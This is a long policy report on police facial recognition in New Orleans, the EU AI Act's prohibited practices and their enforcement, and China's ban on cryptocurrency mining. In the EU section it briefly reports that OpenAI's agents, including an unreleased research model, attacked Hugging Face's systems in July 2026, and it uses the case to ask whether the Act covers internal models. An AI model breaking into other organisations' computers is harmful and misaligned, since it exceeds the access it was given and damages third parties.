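When a camera found a match, officers who had installed the group's app received an alert with the person's location and could go there to try to make an arrest. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* reports dozens of arrests involving the system since 2023. The city had no contract with Project NOLA, and the council's safeguards did not work because no officer filed a request and no state examiner checked the match.

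The 2022 ordinance let police use matches that someone volunteered, so the legality of the alerts depends on whether they count as volunteered. Lagarde says that the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had once assured him that live alerts complied with the ordinance. The ACLU argues that police were using exactly the kind of surveillance tool the ordinance prohibits. The ACLU's reading is better, because officers who install an app to receive a constant supply of matches have arranged to get them, whereas a shopkeeper who recognises a thief and calls the police has volunteered a tip.

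Kirkpatrick stopped the alerts in April 2025 after one of her captains questioned them. She acted about two months after the Washington Post began asking for records and a month before it published its investigation. In June she asked the council to permit live alerts. She argued that the technology was valuable because police had used facial recognition to find one of ten men who escaped from the city's jail in May.

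Two council members, Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green, proposed an ordinance to authorise the practice. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Calls on New Orleans City Council* (2025) objected that it would violate the Fourth Amendment by giving police warrantless access to a system for tracking people's movements. Other opponents feared that federal agents would use the system against immigrants. Thomas withdrew the proposal in August after several postponements. A spokesperson said the proposal needed further study, partly because of a new state law on immigration enforcement, according to Axios's *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

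Even those who wanted live recognition disagreed about who should own the camera network. Kirkpatrick preferred city ownership, arguing that a government cannot protect privacy through a private business it does not control. Lagarde considered his own network more accountable because any host who disliked it could unplug a camera, though the pedestrians it scans have no such power. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana warned that the state or federal government might take over a city-owned network, whatever the city's ordinance said.

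### After the suspension

Lagarde told reporters in late 2025 that he still ran searches for state and federal agencies even after the pause. He also kept track of whom the New Orleans police were looking for and sent them what he called "unsolicited" tips when a camera spotted one of these people.

Emails suggest that officers solicited some of the contact. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes police records obtained by the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber. In November 2025, seven months into the pause, officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of people they wanted him to find. He told one detective that he hoped to switch the system back on for the department soon and that he had reactivated her account. Wollenweber says that the department never ordered officers to stop using the system.

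The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints, saying that sending a photograph was not a "use" of facial recognition. Under that interpretation, even an officer who requested a search every day would not be using the technology. Stanley, an ACLU analyst, infers that the practice was probably continuing in April 2026 but acknowledges he has no proof. The records Wollenweber received end in November.

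The council, the Louisiana legislature and the courts do not appear to have decided in 2026 whether police may use Project NOLA's matches. Two city decisions that August left the rules on facial recognition unchanged. The council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026), and at the end of the month the city declined to apply for a federal grant for high-tech policing that came with demands to help with deportations (Truthout, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*).

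Police can also get information from private systems other than Project NOLA. In The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), the head of a local youth charity writes that facial recognition falsely linked him to a crime after a casino passed inaccurate information to the police. He says he asked the city for an apology for months and at first got no answer. In the opinion piece *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026), Bruce Reilly complains that the city held nobody accountable for the police department's violations.

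### Effects on crime

Supporters of Project NOLA credit it with part of a sharp fall in crime in New Orleans. Police and reporters usually cite arrest counts. Dozens of arrests followed live alerts, and New York's police attributed nearly 3,000 arrests over five and a half years to facial recognition. These counts cannot test the supporters' claim, because some of those suspects might have been caught by other means. A fair test would compare districts that had such cameras with similar districts that did not.

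The federal audit measured only whether ordinary searches helped investigators, and found that 18 of 19 did not. This makes it doubtful that the 2020 ban on such searches had kept New Orleans police from solving many cases. The result does not apply to live alerts, which the audit did not mention. The searches may also have failed more because of the slow procedure or poor photographs than because of the software.

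### Virginia and San Francisco

In 2021 Virginia's legislature barred local police from using facial recognition without its express authorisation. In 2022 it authorised them to use it for listed purposes but kept the stricter rule for live systems. ASIS, citing the Post, lists Virginia with Maryland, Montana and Vermont as states that prohibit police from identifying or tracking people in real time. New Orleans made a similar compromise in 2022. In both places, lawmakers gave up the ban on ordinary searches first and kept the ban on live surveillance, at least in law.

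San Francisco's ban is the best example of one that has lasted, though with reservations. It survived Proposition E, a March 2024 measure that let police try other new surveillance tools for a year before seeking approval. The city's code, as published by the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, still forbids using the technology or its results. However, Proposition E exempted police cameras and drones from much of the chapter that contains the ban. The ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so it should still cover facial recognition on those devices, but police could cite the exemption to argue that it does not.

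The evidence of compliance is weaker. The five known requests, none of which produced a match, are few for a large police force, and after the 2020 case the department said it could not use any identification from facial recognition software. But if Boudin is right about the fliers, the actual number of searches is much higher. Portland's ban is broader than San Francisco's, but that doesn't show that police and shops obey it.

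### Clauses that would have closed the gaps

The first weakness is the verb that defines what a ban forbids. New Orleans police could claim that asking for a search was not "using" the technology. That claim would have been harder to make under the text that Harrison and Davila (2019) proposed for Berkeley, California, in *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*. The text also forbade "requesting" either the technology or information obtained from it. Berkeley later passed a ban. The New Orleans ordinance of 2020 had also excluded evidence that a city official requested, but the council allowed requests again two years later.

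A rule on unsolicited results has to distinguish one-off tips from a regular supply. San Francisco requires approval for any agreement, even an oral one, under which an outsider "regularly provides" surveillance data to a department. Such a clause could cover an arrangement like Project NOLA's, which had no written contract, but someone would have to prove that an agreement existed. A stricter rule would forbid officers to act on repeated matches from the same source, even without an agreement to receive them.

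A ban on city departments leaves private operators free to run the searches, so they need a separate rule. Portland's law would cover cameras in bars and casinos but not necessarily those on private homes. Austin's resolution prohibits private companies from using facial recognition on city property. Stanley reports that New Orleans police had allowed Project NOLA to put cameras on city property. A rule like Austin's would have prevented this if it also covered non-profits. A ban can also define the technology too narrowly. The Marshall Project describes a tool that most facial recognition laws don't cover because it tracks people by body size, hair and clothing. New Orleans had banned this kind of software in 2020.

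San Francisco's annual report revealed its five requests, so a duty to keep records has some value even when officers break the rules. A draft New Orleans Police Department policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022), went further by requiring officers to log every request, including those to outside bodies, with the supervisor's name and the result. An officer who ignores a ban may well ignore the log too, but auditors could check it against records kept by whoever ran the search, such as Leander's police or Lagarde, who says he asks for a case number with every request.

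Excluding evidence from banned searches would remove much of the reason to break a ban, since an officer gains little from a search that ruins the prosecution. Neither San Francisco nor Austin included such a rule in its ban. New Orleans came closest with its 2020 ordinance, which let the city use evidence from facial recognition only if no official had requested or known of the search. An exclusion rule would also need a duty to tell defendants about every search, because a lawyer who doesn't know about a search cannot ask a judge to exclude its results.

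San Francisco allows people affected by a violation to sue the city, but only if the department has not corrected it within 30 days of written notice, and they can seek court orders but not damages. This remedy works for a camera that the city can switch off, but it does little about a ten-minute search that ended months ago, because the department can promise not to repeat it and leave the plaintiff with nothing to win. Fixed damages for each unlawful search would give people a reason to sue and the city a reason to discipline its officers.

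Austin has started to revise its rules. In February 2026, its council passed a resolution, the *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), which calls for disclosure of surveillance tools and sets out when departments need the council's approval. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act* reports that departments would have 270 days to write their policies and that the city manager was to present a final ordinance in April.

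## The European Union's prohibited uses of AI

The European Union prohibits ten uses of AI by companies and public bodies in 27 countries, whereas San Francisco's ban on facial recognition binds only the departments of one city. The prohibitions are in Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the Union's general law on AI. Eight have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide by a German federal regulator, and the other two since 2 December 2026.

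The Act allows systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, under certain conditions. The provider (the company that develops and sells the system) must test and document it, and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must supervise it properly. In 2026 lawmakers delayed these duties by a year or more, but they kept all eight prohibitions and added two.

### The ten prohibitions and the fines

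*EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025), a guide by Modulos, which sells compliance software, lists the Act's original eight prohibitions. Most have a threshold or an exception.

| Forbidden practice | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only where significant harm results or is likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Only where significant harm results or is likely |
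| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Lawful evaluations for a specific purpose may continue |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | AI may support a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
| Scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database | Targeted collection is not covered |
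| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses may continue |
| Inferring race, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired datasets may continue |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Three exceptions, each with authorisation |
| Making intimate images of real people without consent (from December 2026) | Covers only realistic images; general tools need adequate safeguards |
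| Making child sexual abuse material (from December 2026) | Criminal investigation and safety testing may continue where national law allows |

The fifth prohibition covers the method by which Clearview AI built the database that police near Austin searched.

A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million, while an app maker with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. A small firm with a very profitable forbidden product might accept that risk, so an authority's power to take the product off the market matters more than the fine.

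Each country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies. The prohibition on live facial recognition applies only to law enforcement, so in some countries a breach may not lead to a fine.

### Live facial recognition by police

The Act calls this practice "real-time remote biometric identification", a term that also covers recognition by physical features other than the face. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the Act prohibits only police use of these systems in public places, not their sale. Manufacturers can therefore keep supplying police forces with cameras that the police may use only in exceptional cases.

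The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give reasons for treating live use as especially harmful. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, errors can discriminate by age, ethnicity, sex or disability, and live use leaves little opportunity to check a result before police act on it.

Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

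- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, including murder, rape and armed robbery, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

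None of these exceptions takes effect automatically. Suppose that police in Lyon expect a murder suspect to pass through a railway station. France must already have passed a law that permits this use. The police must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision binds them. The authorisation must limit whom they search for, where and when. In an emergency they can start without authorisation, but must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must also notify the national data protection authority and the body that supervises AI systems, and they cannot make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output.

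The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, so the three purposes and the procedure do not apply to those systems. An intelligence service could search for a foreign spy in the same station with the same cameras and would need no authorisation under the Act. If the police then used the system to look for a burglar, the Act would apply again. Governments largely decide what they call national security, and such operations are secret, so outsiders have little chance of spotting an abuse of this exclusion.

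Denmark and Ireland also have opt-outs that affect the prohibitions on police use of AI. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that these prohibitions rest on the Union's power over data protection, while the others rest on its power over the internal market. Under the EU treaties, Denmark is not bound by the data protection rules for police, and Ireland is bound only in part.

The AI Act classifies identifying people from recorded footage as high-risk but does not forbid it. If the Lyon police miss their suspect on Saturday and search the station's recordings on Monday, Article 26(10) will require them to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They will not need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. The rule does not limit searches to listed serious crimes, but it forbids untargeted searches with no link to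 a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person.

The Act's safeguard for police searches of recordings does not yet apply. Lawmakers postponed it to December 2027 along with other high-risk duties, and police who already have the software by then may not have to comply until August 2030. Until it applies, these searches depend on data protection law and national rules, so a force can avoid most of the Act by waiting an hour before it searches.

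### How governments widened the exceptions

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed four prohibitions in April 2021. In slides from that year, published by the Council of the EU, it called three of them absolute, but not the fourth, on live identification. It also described the list as "deliberately narrow" to avoid hindering innovation. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament then each adopted a position.

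| Text | Suspects police could look for live | Threats that would justify live use |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | 32 kinds of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Imminent threat to life or safety; terrorist attack |
| Council position, December 2022 | The same, plus any offence chosen by national law with a maximum of at least five years | Threat to life, safety, health or critical infrastructure, even if not imminent; terrorist attack |
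| Parliament position, June 2023 | None | None |
| Final Act, 2024 | 16 kinds of offence, with a maximum of at least four years | Imminent threat to life or safety; present or foreseeable terrorist threat |

The governments therefore widened the Commission's exceptions considerably in 2022, and a year later had to defend them against Parliament, which wanted no exceptions. They kept all three exceptions in the final law but gave up part of what they had added. The final list of crimes is shorter than the one the Commission proposed. The governments kept broad wording on terrorism, which covers foreseeable threats as well as present ones.

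The member states' most important gain was outside Article 5. The Commission had proposed excluding only military systems from the law. The Council added an exclusion for national security in 2022, and the final Act kept it. Parliament had also wanted to ban most searches of recorded footage unless a judge approved them and they concerned a serious crime. The final Act instead regulated these searches under its high-risk rules, which made it possible to delay the safeguard two years later.

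The Council's presidency sent the compromise to the governments' ambassadors on 26 January 2024, together with the *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (Council of the EU, 2024). Parliament won more on the number of prohibitions than on the police exceptions. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says that the final Act contained more prohibitions than the Commission had first proposed, and that data protection bodies and campaign groups played an important part in the process.

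### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

The first prominent test of the police prohibition came within weeks of its start. In spring 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, made it possible to ban Pride marches. The ban relied on a 2021 law against showing homosexuality or gender transition to minors. Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ+ surveillance* reports that the authorities could use facial recognition to find people who attended a banned event and fine them up to €550.

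Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who co-chairs its group monitoring the AI Act, called the plan illegal. He argued that police cannot use biometric cameras on peaceful protesters unless the protesters are linked to crimes as serious as homicide or terrorism. The Act's text supports him on live identification, because marching at Pride is not one of the 16 listed crimes, carried a fine rather than four years in prison, and does not threaten anyone's life.

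Hungary's government presented the restrictions as child protection, which was a reason for banning the march but doesn't answer the objection to the cameras. A better defence would have been that police would photograph the crowd and identify people later, which Article 5 does not prohibit. Critics reply that the Act counts identification after a short delay as live, to prevent evasion. A court might well treat a search as live if police had a marcher's name ten minutes after photographing her, while officers could still stop her in the street. If they identified her later and the fine arrived by post after three weeks, Article 5 would probably not apply. The rule on recorded footage might have forbidden that later search, since it requires a link to a crime and Hungary could punish marchers only with a fine, but the rule was not yet in force.

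Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 despite the ban and drew its largest crowd ever, according to The Journal's *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years* (2026). National authorities could not enforce Article 5 until 2 August 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The use of the cameras might therefore have been illegal at the time of the march, but no authority could yet impose the Act's penalties.

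Rights groups asked the EU to take Hungary to court over the new measures. The Commission had already sued over the 2021 law, and in April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it violated the Union's basic values. Police then allowed that year's marches, according to the AFP report *En Hongrie, la majorité pro-UE commence à supprimer les lois anti-LGBT+ d'Orban* (Boursorama, 2026). Accounts of the ruling and its aftermath mention no Commission case against Hungary under Article 5.

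Orbán lost the election that April, and on 13 October the new parliament voted 139–51 to remove the 2021 provisions. According to Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026), Human Rights Watch warned that the government's bill left in place other provisions that had been used to prohibit Pride. Reports of the vote do not mention a repeal of the facial recognition power, so a later government may still be able to use it if it bans another assembly.

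Money may also have encouraged the change. On the day of the vote, the EU released €4.2 billion in frozen funds in return for anti-corruption reforms. Another €3.5 billion remained frozen, partly because of Hungary's policies on LGBT people and child protection, according to Diário de Notícias' *UE congratula-se com a reversão das leis anti-LGBT na Hungria*. The court ruling, the election and perhaps the money removed the immediate threat to marchers, while Article 5 had no visible effect.

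### Which older systems escape

The original prohibitions also apply to systems that were already in use when they took effect. An employer that installed cameras in 2022 to measure its staff's emotions had to stop using them for this by 2 February 2025, unless the purpose was medical or safety-related. Article 111 contains grandfathering rules for the Act's other duties, with different rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

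A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's requirements for it take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, clarified that the date the first unit of a given type and model reached the market determines whether later units are exempt. For example, a company that sells one copy of an applicant-ranking program in November 2027, before the requirements take effect that December, may still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting them. If it sells the first copy in January 2028, every copy must comply. The exemption gives developers a reason to rush a sale before the deadline and to avoid later improvements that would count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.

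Postponing the duties also enlarged this exemption. A ranking program first sold in October 2026 would have been too late to qualify under the original cut-off of 2 August 2026, but it qualifies under the new one.

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act only delays these duties for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, giving their providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so o3 qualifies for the delay. It released GPT-5 on 7 August, after the cut-off, so the duties applied to GPT-5 immediately.

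### The 2026 Omnibus

The Commission proposed the amending law, known as the Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. It mainly delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in recruitment and policing, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

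Industry had campaigned for a delay. In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled one out the next day, but four months later the Commission proposed much of what they had asked for. More than a hundred civil society organisations opposed the wider package of digital reforms that included the Omnibus, arguing that it would dismantle protections for people's rights.

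In the Omnibus's recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to the slow preparation of technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, and the slow appointment of national authorities. They argue that applying the rules on time would have raised costs without justification. The argument has some force, because a small manufacturer can hardly design a product to an unfinished standard. But the governments that voted for the postponement were themselves responsible for appointing the authorities, so part of the official justification was their own failure to do so on time.

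The European Commission's first version, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with the two later dates as a limit. Parliament and the Council made the dates fixed. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but another delay in the standards would bring the same argument for postponement in 2027.

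Negotiators expected to finish the Omnibus in late April 2026 but disagreed over the rules for AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law exempts machinery from most of the Act and leaves it to a separate regulation, which must contain equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members approved the Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the delayed duties would have begun, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

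Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties but added to the prohibitions. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that they withdrew no prohibition already in force. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized gained the smaller companies' lower limit on fines for most breaches, but not for breaches of Article 5, which carry the highest fines. Olson's account of lobbying fits this result. Thousands of businesses had an interest in postponing costly high-risk duties whose details few voters knew. New prohibitions would mainly hurt makers of "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs, and few politicians would defend them publicly.

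### The new bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material

The Commission's proposal contained neither new ban, because it came a month before the scandal over Grok's sexualised pictures. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe how the scandal united Parliament and the Council in support of a prohibition even as they loosened other rules. Existing law required platforms to remove illegal images once they knew of them. The new rules also apply to the systems that make the images.

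A provider breaks the prohibition if its system is intended to make the forbidden material, as with an app advertised for undressing classmates. A provider also breaks it if a system with a lawful purpose makes such material foreseeably and repeatedly, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards. An ordinary image editor would fall under the second case if users could easily produce nude pictures of real people and the provider had no working filter. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that a provider that relies only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

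*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority, who said the measure was "not a strict prohibition" because it concerns a system's purpose and use rather than the technology. This makes it harder to enforce, because an inspector has to judge whether safeguards are good enough, and both filters and ways around them change quickly.

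The definition of intimate imagery is also narrow, covering only realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Under the Omnibus's recitals, a partly nude image that reveals no intimate parts is outside the ban. One of the Grok pictures that caused outrage showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, told Soares that pictures showing Muslim women without their hijabs can also be a serious violation of privacy. The narrow wording protects artists and makers of clothing try-on apps, but it leaves providers free to offer some of the images that victims complained about.

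Users break the ban only if they make the forbidden material deliberately. The Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a nude picture of a classmate at home therefore does not break the Act, though he may be committing a crime under national law. From 2027 an EU directive will require every member state to criminalise making and then publishing such pictures.

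Open-weight models remain difficult to regulate. Their developers must include reasonable safeguards, and under the recitals, what they must do about misuse depends partly on how the model is released. But a developer is not responsible under the second rule if users can get forbidden images only through significant technical modification. Someone who removes the filters and offers the result as a nudification service becomes a provider, whom the authorities can punish if they can find and reach him.

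### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026, 16 months after fines became possible. Few investigations of any kind are public. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission published guidelines on the original prohibitions on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began. The guidelines do not bind courts, so the meaning of the prohibitions is still largely untested.

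One reason is that some countries have nobody to enforce the prohibitions. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators by 2 December, and that 11 countries had made only temporary appointments. That leaves 13 of the 27 with permanent regulators, although the deadline was August 2025. Regulators also need legal powers, and Soares found in June that many national authorities lacked them. The Bundesnetzagentur and the Luxembourg authority can explain the prohibitions to companies, but building a case against a provider abroad is much harder.

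On the day the new bans began, nine of the EU's ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Their providers had not left voluntarily in the four months between the Omnibus taking effect and the start of the ban. This is a poor measure of how well the ban will work, since regulators had only had a few hours to act. If most of the ten are still available in mid-2027, that will be much stronger evidence that the ban is not being enforced.

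The Commission first questioned the companies through which people find the apps. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it asked Google's and Apple's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. It used its powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. A few large companies with European offices are easier to reach than dozens of anonymous websites, and an app removed from search results and stores can lose most of its customers. The Commission is also taking comments on draft guidelines for the new bans until 8 January 2027.

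The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those built into very large platforms. Grok is in the second group because it is part of X. National authorities, which are the weaker part of the enforcement system, normally supervise a small nudification site that runs on someone else's model.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

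Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, but not national authorities, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing. Under Article 93 it can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore ban the deployment of a frontier model, though the Act calls such an order a request and enforces it through fines.

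This could change the Commission's position in disputes like the one over Anthropic's Mythos. By May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic several times but had not obtained access to the model. A spokesperson told AFP that the Commission would ensure it got access if necessary once its powers began in August, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). By early December the Commission had not announced any order to restrict or withdraw a model.

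It is uncertain whether the power extends to models that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover them. She begins with the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

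The Act's duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the market. Under a recital, they do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Both conditions are open to dispute. A model that writes most of the code for a company's next commercial model may be essential to a product, and a model that breaks into another company's computers may well affect people's rights. OpenAI or another developer could answer that the condition about rights was meant to cover uses that routinely affect people, not accidents during research.

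Even if the Act covers an unreleased model, the power to restrict, withdraw or recall it would be of little use, because those steps are meant for products already on the market. The Commission would have to rely instead on its power to demand that the provider reduce a serious risk, and it would first need to know that the model existed.

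## Central restrictions and local governments in China: cryptocurrency mining and OpenClaw

The European Union relies on 27 member states to enforce its prohibitions, and many of them still lack a permanent regulator. China's central government has more control over its provinces, cities and districts because the Communist Party appoints and promotes their leaders. But it also needs those leaders to carry out its orders, even when this reduces local revenue. The central government banned cryptocurrency mining nationwide in 2021, but by late 2025 China had about a seventh of the world's Bitcoin mining power. In March 2026, central bodies warned state offices, firms and banks against installing OpenClaw, an AI agent, while several local governments were offering money to companies that built on it.

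### Why local officials enforce some orders and neglect others

In *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (1999), the political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li asked why rural officials enforced unpopular policies, such as birth limits and tax collection, but neglected popular ones, such as village elections. They traced this to how superiors assessed the officials. Superiors could count births and taxes, and an official who missed those targets could lose a bonus or a promotion. It was harder to measure whether an election had been fair, and the villagers who knew had little influence on officials' careers.

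Superiors can also judge officials by economic growth. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, found that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion, and less likely to lose office, when their provinces grew faster. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no evidence that growth improved the rank of Central Committee members. In their data, ties to top leaders, education and provincial revenue collection predicted rank. Under either account, an official has reason to protect a lucrative business.

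Suppose a county earns 30 million yuan a year from a Bitcoin mine that buys its surplus electricity. A national ban costs the county all of that income, while the benefit of saving energy is spread over the whole country. The county's leaders have good reason to close the mine if the province sends inspectors and marks them down for any violations, but also good reason to tolerate it once the inspections stop. Forbidden production can therefore survive in particular places under a national ban, as production of the ozone-depleting chemical CFC-11 did in eastern China.

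### The 2021 ban on mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve puzzles, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. Electricity is their main running cost, so miners set up where it is cheap.

The government's reasons for the ban concerned both mining itself and speculation in virtual currencies. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, objected that mining used a lot of energy, emitted a lot of carbon and contributed little to the economy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The central bank's concern was financial, and the People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* links speculation in virtual currencies to fraud, illegal fundraising and money laundering.

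Regional authorities acted before the national notice. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) reports that Inner Mongolia opened a platform for the public to report mines and then proposed tough penalties for the companies involved. In June, authorities in Xinjiang, Qinghai and Sichuan ordered mines to close. The NDRC, the central bank and nine other bodies then issued the national notice, which the NDRC published on 24 September. It strictly prohibited new mining projects and made this prohibition a criterion for assessing local governments' energy saving. O'Brien and Li's reasoning implies that this criterion should have made the ban harder for local officials to neglect, because their superiors could assess them on it.

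State-owned entities were among the miners. Ouyang (2021), in *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*, reports that in November 2021 the NDRC said it would concentrate on them and on industrial-scale mining. An article on the Chinese news site 环球网, *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿*, adds that some mines had posed as cloud computing businesses or data centres to avoid supervision.

Shanghai tried to close that gap with 上海市经济信息化委's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), a notice to companies that run data centres. The companies first had to check their own sites for mining, stop any they found and send in a signed pledge by 25 June 2022. A company that broke its pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on its public credit record. The city said it would also do its own monitoring for mining.

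### How much mining stopped

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, has estimated each country's share of miners' computing power. It measures this power in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion calculations.

| Month | China's share of world mining power | Approximate power in China |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Not given |
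| April 2021 | 46% | 69 EH/s, if the network was as large as in January |
| July and August 2021 | Near zero | Near zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s |

China's share of bitcoin mining had fallen by nearly 30 percentage points before the crackdown, so the ban does not explain the whole decline from 2019. Most miners join a pool, which combines the power of many machines and divides the winnings. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) explains that the centre located the machines using data from four pools, with about 37 percent of the network's power between them, on where their members were connecting from. If Chinese miners made up a larger share of those pools than of others, the estimates for China are too high.

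Miners can also hide their location by connecting through a VPN or another relay abroad, which makes them appear to be in the relay's country. In August 2021 the data placed 9 percent of the world's mining power in Ireland and Germany, where the centre knew of no significant mines.

The figure of zero therefore probably overstates how many miners obeyed. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that nobody could have found or built enough hidden sites within a month to restore 22 percent of the world's mining. More likely, many Chinese miners never stopped, or stopped only briefly, and hid their location that summer by connecting through foreign relays. Distant relays slow the connection and reduce a miner's income, so as the danger seemed to pass, these miners switched to relays inside China, and the country reappeared in the data.

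But the shutdown was real. The whole network lost 38 percent of its computing power in June 2021, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Analysts estimate the total from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, so miners cannot distort it by hiding their location. The loss was close to China's entire share before the crackdown, which suggests that most Chinese miners did switch off at first. About a fifth of the power came back over July and August. Rauchs took this as a sign that miners had moved machines abroad, but some may have restarted in China behind a relay.

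If the April estimate is roughly right, Chinese mining in January 2022 was about two fifths smaller than before the ban. Mining in the rest of the world grew by more than four fifths over the same period. Chinese mining might also have grown without the ban, so the ban may have prevented more mining than the decline suggests. Underground miners relied mainly on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

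### Where the miners went

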